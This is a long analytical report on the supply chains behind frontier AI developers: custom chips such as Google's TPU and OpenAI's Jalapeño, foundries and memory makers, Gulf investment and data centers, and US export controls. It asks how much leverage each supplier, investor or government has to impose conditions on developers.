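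Forkast's claim holds up reasonably well for Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers of compute, but much less so for Google. Google designs the TPUs that Broadcom leases to Anthropic, so nearly half of the yearly payments in the table go toward Google's chips. Under the invented costs above, if replacing that capacity took six months, Anthropic would accept a condition costing up to $5.7 billion to avoid losing all of it. Google probably couldn't take back equipment that Broadcom has already delivered under leases that neither side can cancel. It could more plausibly delay the next generation of chips. Google also sells Claude, owns part of Anthropic and helps finance its data centers.

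All the chip designers in the table also rely on TSMC to make their chips. Hindustan Times reports that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Anthropic can't escape a TSMC shortage by moving from Trainium to TPUs.

Press accounts of the filing describe minimum payments, delivery dates and remedies for breach, but mention no safety test or report that a supplier required in return for capacity. Google probably has the best opportunity to ask for one, because the further TPUs are due from 2028 to 2031 and Anthropic has not yet fixed what it will pay for them.

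## Custom chips: Google's TPU and OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

Anthropic runs Claude on several companies' chips so that it doesn't depend on any one supplier. Google and OpenAI have designed their own chips. Google has used its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for more than a decade, and OpenAI unveiled its first accelerator, Jalapeño, in June 2026. A developer with its own chip can buy less from Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC, which makes Google's, OpenAI's and Nvidia's chips.

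### How a developer gets its own chip

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, deciding which calculations it should do fastest and how data should move between its processing units and memory. They then turn that plan into a layout of billions of transistors and the wiring between them, usually with an experienced partner such as Broadcom. Handing the finished layout to the foundry is called "tape-out".

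The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers and cuts them into chips. Packaging joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. To run a language model, the processor rereads much of the model's stored weights for every few characters of output, so slow memory leaves it idle much of the time. Manufacturers then build the boards and racks, and programmers write the software that lets a model run on the chip.

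The table shows who does each step for Jalapeño. It combines OpenAI's June announcement (2026) with details from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

| Step | Who does it | Timing | OpenAI's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | OpenAI | Hiring began in mid-2024 | Full |
| Physical design | Broadcom with OpenAI | Tape-out in November 2025 | Shared |
| Fabrication | TSMC | First chips by about May 2026 | Limited to what its contracts secure |
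| Memory | Probably Samsung | Not announced | Limited to what its contracts secure |
| Boards and racks | Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with OpenAI | First systems due by the end of 2026 | Shared |
| Software | OpenAI | Under way | Full |

The nine-month development time that OpenAI advertises covers only the period from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took about 16 months to get from first hires to tape-out, which they consider extremely fast. They expect most of the chips to arrive at the end of 2027. At that pace, a developer that started hiring today would have large numbers of chips in about three and a half years.

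Designing an advanced chip typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and buying it in bulk costs far more. Broadcom is arranging over $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's chips, according to The Business Times' *Broadcom plans US$50 billion financing for OpenAI chips, WSJ says*. The lenders in the talks include Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms. OpenAI could reduce its dependence on Nvidia but have to wait for lenders.

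### Google's head start

Google began building TPUs to speed up its search engine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*. The chips it installed in 2015 could only run trained models, but the 2017 generation could also train them. Google now supplies eighth-generation chips to customers and is moving its own expansion toward the ninth, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*.

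Google said in December 2024 that it had trained and run Gemini 2.0, then its newest model family, entirely on TPUs. Nvidia could not have stopped that work by refusing to sell GPUs. Google also owns the data centers and the cloud where the chips run, so no landlord or cloud company could have stopped it either. Google still has less compute than it wants, which is presumably why it rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX.

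For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. That changed in July 2026, when Google's executives described a growing business in selling TPUs for customers' own sites, as Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports. TPUs now also run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* relays an account by Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, of three ways it makes money from TPUs. They leave Google with different amounts of leverage:

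- When Google rents out TPUs in its own cloud, it has usage records and can close an account.
- When a customer such as Anthropic installs TPUs in its own data centers, Google can withhold later deliveries or support, but it can't easily switch off the chips.
- When Google sells through its joint venture with Blackstone, it would probably need its partner's agreement to refuse a customer.

Oracle announced in October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud too. Oracle, rather than Google, could then close a TPU customer's account there. Google earns more by selling its chips this widely, but it gives up some of the control that makes a cloud company useful as an intermediary.

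ServerNews quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments is tied to TPUs. An unnamed source in The Straits Times says OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs, but the companies have not announced terms.

Kuo estimates that in 2028 and 2029 OpenAI will seek about 12 million TPUs and Anthropic about 14 million. He expects total shipments of 30 to 33 million in those years. If his figures are right, the two companies want around four-fifths of the supply. Google also needs TPUs for Gemini, so it seems unlikely that everyone will get what they ask for. Google would then have to choose between its own models and those of two rivals, and could ask for something other than money in return for priority.

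### Jalapeño beside Nvidia

OpenAI has agreed to obtain 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators from Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. OpenAI has also agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and the Ohio campus will hold about 8 gigawatts of Nvidia's. The custom chips make up 42% of this combined 24 gigawatts. Their share of all OpenAI's planned capacity is probably lower, because the total leaves out Nvidia's chips at other sites.

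Very little of the 10 gigawatts exists yet. OpenAI expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On December 1, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing 300 megawatts of the chips, 3% of the total, for a data center it would lease from SB Energy. The site is very unlikely to be the Ohio campus, which allows only Nvidia's equipment. SB Energy's lenders were reportedly discussing interest rates in the high teens, which suggests that they consider the project risky.

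The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip to others, according to Axios, so Microsoft may be buying them mainly to run OpenAI's models. If so, Microsoft would own many of the chips that OpenAI designed to become more independent.

Jalapeño seems to be a good chip. In tests on three openly available models, it produced more text per unit of electricity than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues could test. It also beat the best published results for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, on that measure, and roughly matched them on cost. These results merit caution because OpenAI supplied all the figures and the reviewers watched only some of the tests in its lab. The tests also used short exchanges, which are easier to optimize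 for than the long sessions of AI agents.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, so it still needs Nvidia or another supplier for training. But if OpenAI moves its ChatGPT traffic to Jalapeño, it can train models on the GPUs that previously handled that traffic. This helps most when the freed GPUs are in one large cluster.

The software may matter as much as the hardware. OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote much of the low-level code that fits models to Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues saw speeds more than double in some tests in under two weeks. They suggest that Nvidia's software advantage may be disappearing, but this is premature because their evidence covers only one chip and three models. If AI systems can do this work reliably, though, moving to any new chip will become cheaper and quicker, and every chip supplier will have less leverage.

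### The other custom chips

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla also design accelerators. Chip companies rarely name their memory suppliers, so the table is incomplete on that point.

| Chip | Designer | Foundry | Memory supplier | Known frontier use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU | Google with Broadcom | TSMC | Not confirmed | Trains and runs Gemini and Claude |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI with Broadcom | TSMC | Probably Samsung | Has run an OpenAI model in the lab |
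| Trainium | Amazon | TSMC | Not confirmed | Trains and runs Claude |
| Maia | Microsoft | TSMC | Not confirmed | Microsoft announced it partly for running OpenAI's models |
| MTIA | Meta with Broadcom | TSMC | Not confirmed | None confirmed; early versions ranked posts and ads |
| AI5 | Tesla with Global Unichip | TSMC and Samsung | Not confirmed | None; Tesla plans to use it in cars and robots |

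Only the TPU and Trainium have a long record with frontier models. The Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch reported in *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) that Amazon was expanding the supply of Trainium in November 2026. Shan and colleagues write that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programs have not succeeded yet, even though both companies have worked on them for much longer than OpenAI has. Money evidently isn't enough to produce a competitive chip, so other developers may not be able to repeat OpenAI's quick start. Anthropic, which confirmed in August that it wants to set up its own chip design effort, may face the same difficulty.

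A company with a finished chip design still needs wafers, and may have to wait for them if the foundry has too little capacity. Tesla hoped to produce its AI5 chip in volume in 2027, but TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML* reports that this will probably slip. Tesla's design partner, Global Unichip, apparently gave its limited share of TSMC's capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

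### Which suppliers lose leverage

Custom chips should weaken Nvidia's control over prices and who gets chips first. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a price of about $26 billion per gigawatt of TPUs, while Nvidia's estimate for the first part of the Ohio campus implies $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Those figures may cover different equipment, and a gigawatt of one chip doesn't do the same work as a gigawatt of another. Still, large customers can use the gap to bargain with Nvidia.

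Custom chips have done little visible damage to Nvidia so far. Nvidia's gross margin was still high in mid-2026 because buyers took nearly everything it could make. Omdia expects custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Custom chips seem more likely to seriously reduce Nvidia's leverage then than now.

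Broadcom has gained much of the leverage that Nvidia may lose. It works with Google, OpenAI and Meta on their chips, leases TPUs to Anthropic and finds lenders to pay for them, so it could delay several frontier developers at once. But Anthropic accounts for about half of the roughly 32 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028. If Broadcom refused to supply Anthropic, it would lose those sales unless it found other buyers, which makes the threat hard to believe.

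Custom chips may, however, make TSMC's leverage easier to use. When TSMC makes a GPU for Nvidia, it generally has no say in which AI developer will receive it. Jalapeño wafers are used only for OpenAI's chip, so TSMC could delay them while still supplying its other customers.

These threats can be compared using the bargaining model. The limit is again S + D × T, and the numbers are invented. Here D is the cost of going without new chips, because the installed ones keep running.

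| Threat | S ($bn) | D ($bn a month) | T (months) | Most the developer would bear ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia refuses a developer that buys only from Nvidia | 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Nvidia refuses a developer that gets half its new chips elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| TSMC refuses to make the developer's own chip, a fifth of its new supply | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18 | 4.1 |
| TSMC and its customers deny the developer every chip TSMC makes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 24 | 24.5 |

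The developer cuts Nvidia's leverage by almost two-thirds when it finds other sources for half its chips. Those sources don't help if the developer is refused everything TSMC makes. TSMC could not organize such a refusal by itself, because Nvidia, Google and AMD would have to agree not to resell to the developer, but a government could order all of them to refuse to supply it.

TSMC would have some advantages as an intermediary. It has no AI model of its own to promote, so it has less reason than Microsoft or SpaceX to present a commercial demand as a safety condition. During a shortage, it can easily resell the freed capacity. But it knows almost nothing about how a developer trains or tests its models, so it would have to ask for something that others can check, such as a certificate from an independent evaluator. No report on these chip programs describes TSMC, Broadcom or a memory maker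 asking for one.

### Foundry, memory and lithography

The market research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC had about 70% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Its share of advanced AI chips is higher, as the table of custom chips suggests. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that SK hynix had 62% of that market in the same quarter, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Samsung has probably gained ground since then with HBM4, the newest type.

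Memory is already in short supply. TrendForce forecasts that the average price of high-bandwidth memory will rise by 121% in 2027, according to *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026). The article also says that Altman met the leaders of Samsung, SK Group and TSMC on a trip to South Korea and Taiwan in the autumn of 2026, reportedly to discuss memory and the production of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI now depends on these companies more directly than it did when it left memory supply and chip production to Nvidia.

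TSMC has its own powerful supplier, the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Customers have booked ASML's current EUV models through 2027, according to the Thai news site PostToday's *ASML ยึดหัวหาด กวาดยอดจองเครื่องผลิตชิปล้ำยุค High NA ถึง 2027* (2026). ASML has also planned price increases that could cost TSMC billions and have reportedly frustrated it (Shilov, 2026, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*), but TSMC seems unable to do much about them.

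ASML would be a poor choice for enforcing a condition on a particular AI model, because its machines take a long time to affect the supply of chips and a factory that already has them can keep running for years. ASML could not stop a training run in 2027, although it can influence how many chips the world will have in 2029.

### Samsung, Intel and Musk's factory

OpenAI's most obvious alternative to TSMC is Samsung. In September 2026, the head of OpenAI's Korean office spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on its next chips. OpenAI then told Tom's Hardware that it had not announced plans to manufacture there. Samsung and Broadcom have a partnership, worth over $200 billion through 2030, that covers chipmaking, memory and packaging, so OpenAI could manufacture at Samsung if it pays to adapt its design. Supply-chain reports suggest that OpenAI is considering TSMC's A16 process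 for its second chip.

Samsung would give OpenAI a second foundry, but it probably also supplies Jalapeño's memory. If OpenAI moved much of its production to Samsung, one company could delay both the processor and its memory. OpenAI would be best protected if it split each between two suppliers, but it would have to pay for extra design work and testing.

Musk has the most ambitious plan. SpaceX and Tesla are setting up a joint venture called Terafab, which would make, package and test chips and memory on one site in Grimes County, Texas. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a $16.8 billion bet on replacing scarce chips with their own supply. Musk hopes for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but told investors that he put "big error bars" on the date (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026).

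Terafab's long-term targets are hard to take at face value because it has not made a chip in volume. It aims to produce a terawatt of AI computing hardware a year, about 30 times everything Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028. It has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, including 700,000 for memory. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk, Samsung kadar bellek üretmek için kolları sıvadı* notes that the memory wafers alone would roughly equal Samsung's current output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Samsung took decades to reach that output.

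Terafab would also rely heavily on outside suppliers. It told ASML in the summer that it might want up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, which relays The Information. The machines would cost about $40 billion, more than twice Terafab's present budget, excluding buildings and other equipment. ASML's forecasts had included very little of this demand. At least one machine due at the end of 2026 may not arrive until early 2027.

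Terafab is relying on Intel for its manufacturing process. It has started to receive information about 14A, Intel's newest process, and Intel's staff are helping it choose equipment. If construction runs late, Intel's factories could make Tesla's next chips instead. Terafab has also talked to TSMC about licensing TSMC's process, but a deal seems unlikely. Musk has opposed letting TSMC own part of the site or run it, so control may be one of the obstacles.

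If Intel can make competitive chips in volume, developers other than Musk's companies would benefit too, because they could use it as a third foundry beside TSMC and Samsung. TSMC's threat to refuse a custom chip would then matter less. Intel is unlikely to help anyone much before 2028, because a developer would have to adapt its design to Intel's process and test the result, and Intel would need EUV machines from ASML to expand.

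## Gulf money and Gulf data centers

Developers that design chips and build data centers need a lot of money and electricity, and the Gulf states offer both. The sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) control more than $4 trillion, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*. State investors from three of these countries have bought shares in frontier AI developers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also offer sites with power.

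Like any other shareholder, a Gulf fund has little leverage over a developer once it has paid for its shares. A government that hosts a data center has leverage for as long as the site exists, because it could cut off the electricity or seize the machines.

### Small stakes in three rivals

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi, the UAE's richest emirate, conceived the investment company MGX in 2023 to invest in AI, and that MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Qatar invests through the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns the AI company Humain, which bought the Saudi stake in xAI.

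| Investor | Developer and size of the round | Date | Amount | Share of the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QIA | Anthropic, $13 billion | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| MGX | Anthropic, $30 billion | February 2026 | "Hundreds of millions" under discussion | About 3% at most |
| QIA | Anthropic, $30 billion | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| MGX and QIA | Anthropic, $65 billion | May 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
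| MGX | OpenAI, $122 billion | March 2026 | Under $9 billion | Under 8% |
| UAE funds, including MGX | OpenAI, $30 billion planned | In talks, October 2026 | Up to $10 billion | Up to a third |
| Humain | xAI, $20 billion | Early 2026 | $3 billion | 15% |
| MGX and QIA | xAI, $20 billion | January 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Of these investors, only Humain has published the exact amount it invested, which it announced in February (HUMAIN, 2026). Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five co-leaders of its February round, but the amount MGX invested comes from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). QIA confirmed its first investment in Anthropic without giving a figure, and Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that QIA joined the next two rounds. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN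 invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that MGX and QIA invested in xAI.

MGX and many other backers together provided less than $9 billion of OpenAI's March round, based on figures in The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion, and individual investors provided more than $3 billion. MGX's own share was probably much less than $9 billion.

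No Gulf investor has announced receiving a board seat or a veto in return for its money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon and Alphabet were the only significant shareholders named in Anthropic's prospectus, which suggests that each Gulf fund held under 5%. Even a larger shareholder would struggle to direct Anthropic, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters and a trust elects most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Humain called itself "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI, but its stake came to about 0.24% of SpaceX after the two companies merged.

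### Amodei's memo

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds, but that year an investment firm from the UAE bought Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. On July 20, 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) gives its date.

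Amodei's main argument was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He also argued that Anthropic would achieve little by abstaining alone, because the United States had failed to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained from ever closer ties with the region, and the industry had no common position. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "now stuck with it as an individual company".

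But he called it a real downside that the investment would enrich "dictators". He also worried that investors gain "some soft power" by holding out the prospect of money in later rounds, and that Anthropic might find it hard to raise the largest sums without giving investors more than shares. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, having argued in an essay the year before that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

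Amodei's answer was to keep the investments "purely financial". Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he considered it dangerous to put key AI hardware in the hands of authoritarian governments. He was happy to sell Claude in the region as long as Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy. Tangermann sees the memo as a company abandoning its ethics for money. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but a government with the servers on its territory might be able to copy a model or switch it off, which a shareholder with no special rights cannot do.

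QIA invested about six weeks after the memo, and MGX followed in February 2026. Anthropic has so far put the data centers it is developing with Fluidstack in the United States.

In hindsight, Amodei probably overestimated how much Anthropic needed this money. By thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and spent very little of it. Three of the firms that led the May round reportedly put in $2 billion each, and the Gulf funds did not lead it and may well have put in less. Anthropic could surely have replaced that much by then, but this was much harder to foresee in July 2025, when the company was worth a fraction as much.

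### How a passive shareholder could gain influence

One worry about Gulf money is that state funds will not ask for safety measures, so a developer can take their money to avoid investors who would. The funds' stated reasons for investing are commercial. A person quoted in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) said QIA chose Anthropic for its lead in business software and code generation, and thinks of language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks. The National (2026) reports that MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "safety and interpretability research". But Darasha's account of the round contains the same phrase, so MGX was probably repeating Anthropic's own description of how it would spend the money.

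Western investors have not been noticeably better than Gulf investors at imposing safety conditions. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI's March round conditional on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Investors can evidently attach conditions to very large sums, but Amazon used this power to protect its return. So far, Gulf money has mostly given developers a way to avoid safety conditions if other investors demanded them, but no investor was doing so.

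The other worry is that the state wants influence for itself. The usual reply is that a small passive stake gives it very little. If UAE funds invested $10 billion in OpenAI at the planned valuation of $1.4 trillion, they would own about 0.7% of it. The funds also have a legal reason to stay passive, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign stakes that bring control, board seats or access to sensitive technology.

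OpenAI seemed to feel little pressure to bargain in October. Lead investors normally negotiate the terms of a round, but OpenAI presented its valuation as fixed before it had settled on one, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). Suppose the UAE funds had refused to invest unless OpenAI accepted a condition costing it $2 billion, and that without them OpenAI could raise the same $30 billion only at a valuation 5% lower (both the $2 billion and the 5% are invented). OpenAI would then have to sell 2.2% of the company instead of 2.1%, which would cost its existing shareholders about $1.5 billion, so it would refuse the condition. If the valuation had to fall by 10%, the cost would be about $3.3 billion and OpenAI would accept the condition.

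Given Amodei's point about soft power, this calculation should also include future funding rounds. A developer that expects to ask the same fund for billions every year has a reason not to annoy it, so the fund can have influence without making a demand that outsiders could notice. Anthropic has little to fear from this at present because it has a large cash reserve. OpenAI is more exposed because it has postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027.

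The reply also considers only the stake, but Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's host and customer as well as its investor. On November 2, 2026, the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company, to plan oil production and business decisions, and Abu Dhabi investment firms signed further agreements with OpenAI (UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX and controls G42, which is building OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi. MGX owns under 1% of OpenAI and could not credibly threaten it over a vote, but Sheikh Tahnoun could also delay the data center, which is a more serious threat.

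MGX has invested in all three rivals, so it could favor whichever was most accommodating. But harming any of them would hurt its own investments, and it has shown no sign of trying.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on the UAE-US AI Campus. The campus is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. G42 has said it is discussing the other 4 gigawatts with large American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

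| Party | Role at Stargate UAE | What it could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khazna, a G42 company | Develops the buildings | The handover of new buildings |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operators, under the 2025 announcement | Staff, software and customers |
| Nvidia | Supplies the accelerators | Later chips |
| UAE government | Controls the territory and G42's wider plans | Power, permits or access to the site |
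| US government | Licenses the chips | Permission to export more of them |

It is less clear who will own the computers. If Oracle owns them, as it does at most of OpenAI's American sites, G42 would mainly be a landlord. If G42 owns them, OpenAI would rent computing capacity from a company that a national security adviser controls.

Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and was installing equipment inside, its commercial chief Greg Jasmin told the Khaleej Times in *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). This first phase was due in the third quarter of 2026. It was almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, so it narrowly missed that date. In October 2025, G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years.

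Officials and journalists have given differing accounts of what the estimated $30 billion cost covers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies it to all 5 gigawatts, whereas *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, applies it to the 1-gigawatt cluster. The second reading is far more plausible. Nvidia's estimate for Ohio implies at least $35 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment alone, so $30 billion would be a low price even for 1 gigawatt.

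War broke out in the region in February 2026, and Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map, naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

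Khazna says its existing data centers kept running. It also says the conflict did not delay the campus, because it had already bought the equipment and stored it on site. But the six people who spoke to Reuters described a substantial change of plan. They said that after the first phase, the UAE would probably spread the remaining data centers across the country, put some underground and add interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 says work is going as planned. Neither the new layout nor its cost had been settled by September.

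Iran can therefore interrupt OpenAI's computing, although it neither supplies nor funds the company. At present it could not interrupt much, because the first phase is 2% of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI set out to secure for Stargate, and OpenAI could move work elsewhere if it had spare machines. If the full gigawatt were built, an attack or a quarrel with the UAE would do OpenAI considerably more harm.

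### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain, an investor in xAI, also agreed with it in November 2025 to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centers in Saudi Arabia and to deploy Grok there. If they build the data centers, the capacity would equal nearly 30% of what SpaceX reported for September 2026, and Musk's AI business would depend on a Saudi state company for part of its compute. Humain also plans to install up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh with Amazon.

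Funding for these sites is less certain than the announcements suggest. Humain has a non-binding agreement with a Saudi infrastructure fund for up to $1.2 billion toward 250 megawatts, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*. At Nvidia's lowest cost figure for Ohio, the full $1.2 billion would pay for about a seventh of the computing equipment.

### Export licenses

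American export rules cover even the accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they rely on American technology. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to ship the most powerful accelerators to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The seller states who will receive them and for what use, and the department can refuse the license or attach conditions to it.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. If each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling, G42's allowance would use about 70 megawatts, or about a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. Filling the campus will therefore take many more approvals, whether for G42 or for an American company that ships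 its own chips there. Each new application gives the US government another chance to set terms.

The US government has asked for more than security at the sites. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times. The announced terms protect American technology but do not require OpenAI to test a model before training or releasing it, although a license could in principle include such a rule.

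### How G42 gave up Chinese equipment

G42 had accepted a similar condition two years earlier. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that advanced technology could reach China through it. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings.

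Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. The New York Times reported that the deal included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations and that the Biden administration had been closely involved in the negotiations.

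This is a clear case of a government obtaining a condition through a supplier. G42 had poor alternatives because it could not get comparable chips or cloud services without American approval. Microsoft had little to lose by insisting on the condition, since G42 became a larger customer as it left Chinese suppliers. Compliance was also easy to check, because an inspector can look for Huawei's machines in a data center.

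G42 began to leave China before Microsoft invested, so the investment was probably more a reward for leaving than the original cause. The US government made the threat. Microsoft offered an attractive alternative and, through Smith's board seat, a way to monitor G42 afterwards. The same arrangement could be used to enforce a safety condition, but only if a government wanted that condition as much as Washington wanted the Chinese equipment gone.

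### Whose control remains

Gulf funds only partly reduce developers' dependence on Western investors. In the rounds with known figures, they supplied a minority of the money, usually alongside American firms that had the same access to the developer. They matter most when a round is hard to fill, as OpenAI's might be if the UAE funds do provide a third of it. The developer would then find it easier to refuse a safety condition from an American investor.

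The US government keeps much more control over Gulf compute, though mainly over its growth. If the government stopped issuing licenses, the UAE could not turn to AMD or Google for comparable chips, because their advanced chips need licenses too, and buying Chinese chips would break its promise. OpenAI would suffer less than the UAE, because it could look for another site. Licenses therefore give the government strong influence over what the UAE does with its data centers, but less over OpenAI.

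The US government also has less control over the chips once they arrive. The first phase can power about 100,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, enough for a serious training run. The US government could order American companies to stop operating the cluster, but it could not easily remove the machines if the UAE objected. If the UAE seized them, it would lose access to later generations of chips, which is a strong deterrent while it still wants to expand. Spreading the campus over several protected sites would make the chips harder for Iran to hit and probably harder for American inspectors to track.

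## Chinese developers and Huawei's chips

The United States allows sales of advanced accelerators to the Gulf on conditions, but it has mostly blocked sales to China since October 2022. China is therefore the longest test of what happens when someone who controls a chokepoint uses it. Chinese developers can now buy Ascend accelerators from Huawei, a domestic supplier, but most of the leading Chinese models whose hardware outsiders can identify still started on Nvidia's chips.

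### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its first rule, summarized in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and the computers that contain them.

| Date | American step | What followed in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for the best accelerators and for advanced chipmaking tools | Developers buy slower Nvidia chips designed to comply |
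| October 2023 | BIS tightens both controls and covers Chinese companies' purchases abroad | Developers rent accelerators in Southeast Asia |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 entities | Beijing bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April to August 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it again | Regulators discourage companies from buying it |
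| December 2025 to January 2026 | Washington allows the stronger H200 on conditions | Beijing holds up most deliveries |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting accelerators abroad | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

The US rules of December 2024 were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Washington set no condition, such as letting outsiders test their models, that Chinese developers could meet to get the restricted chips, so they could only look for others.

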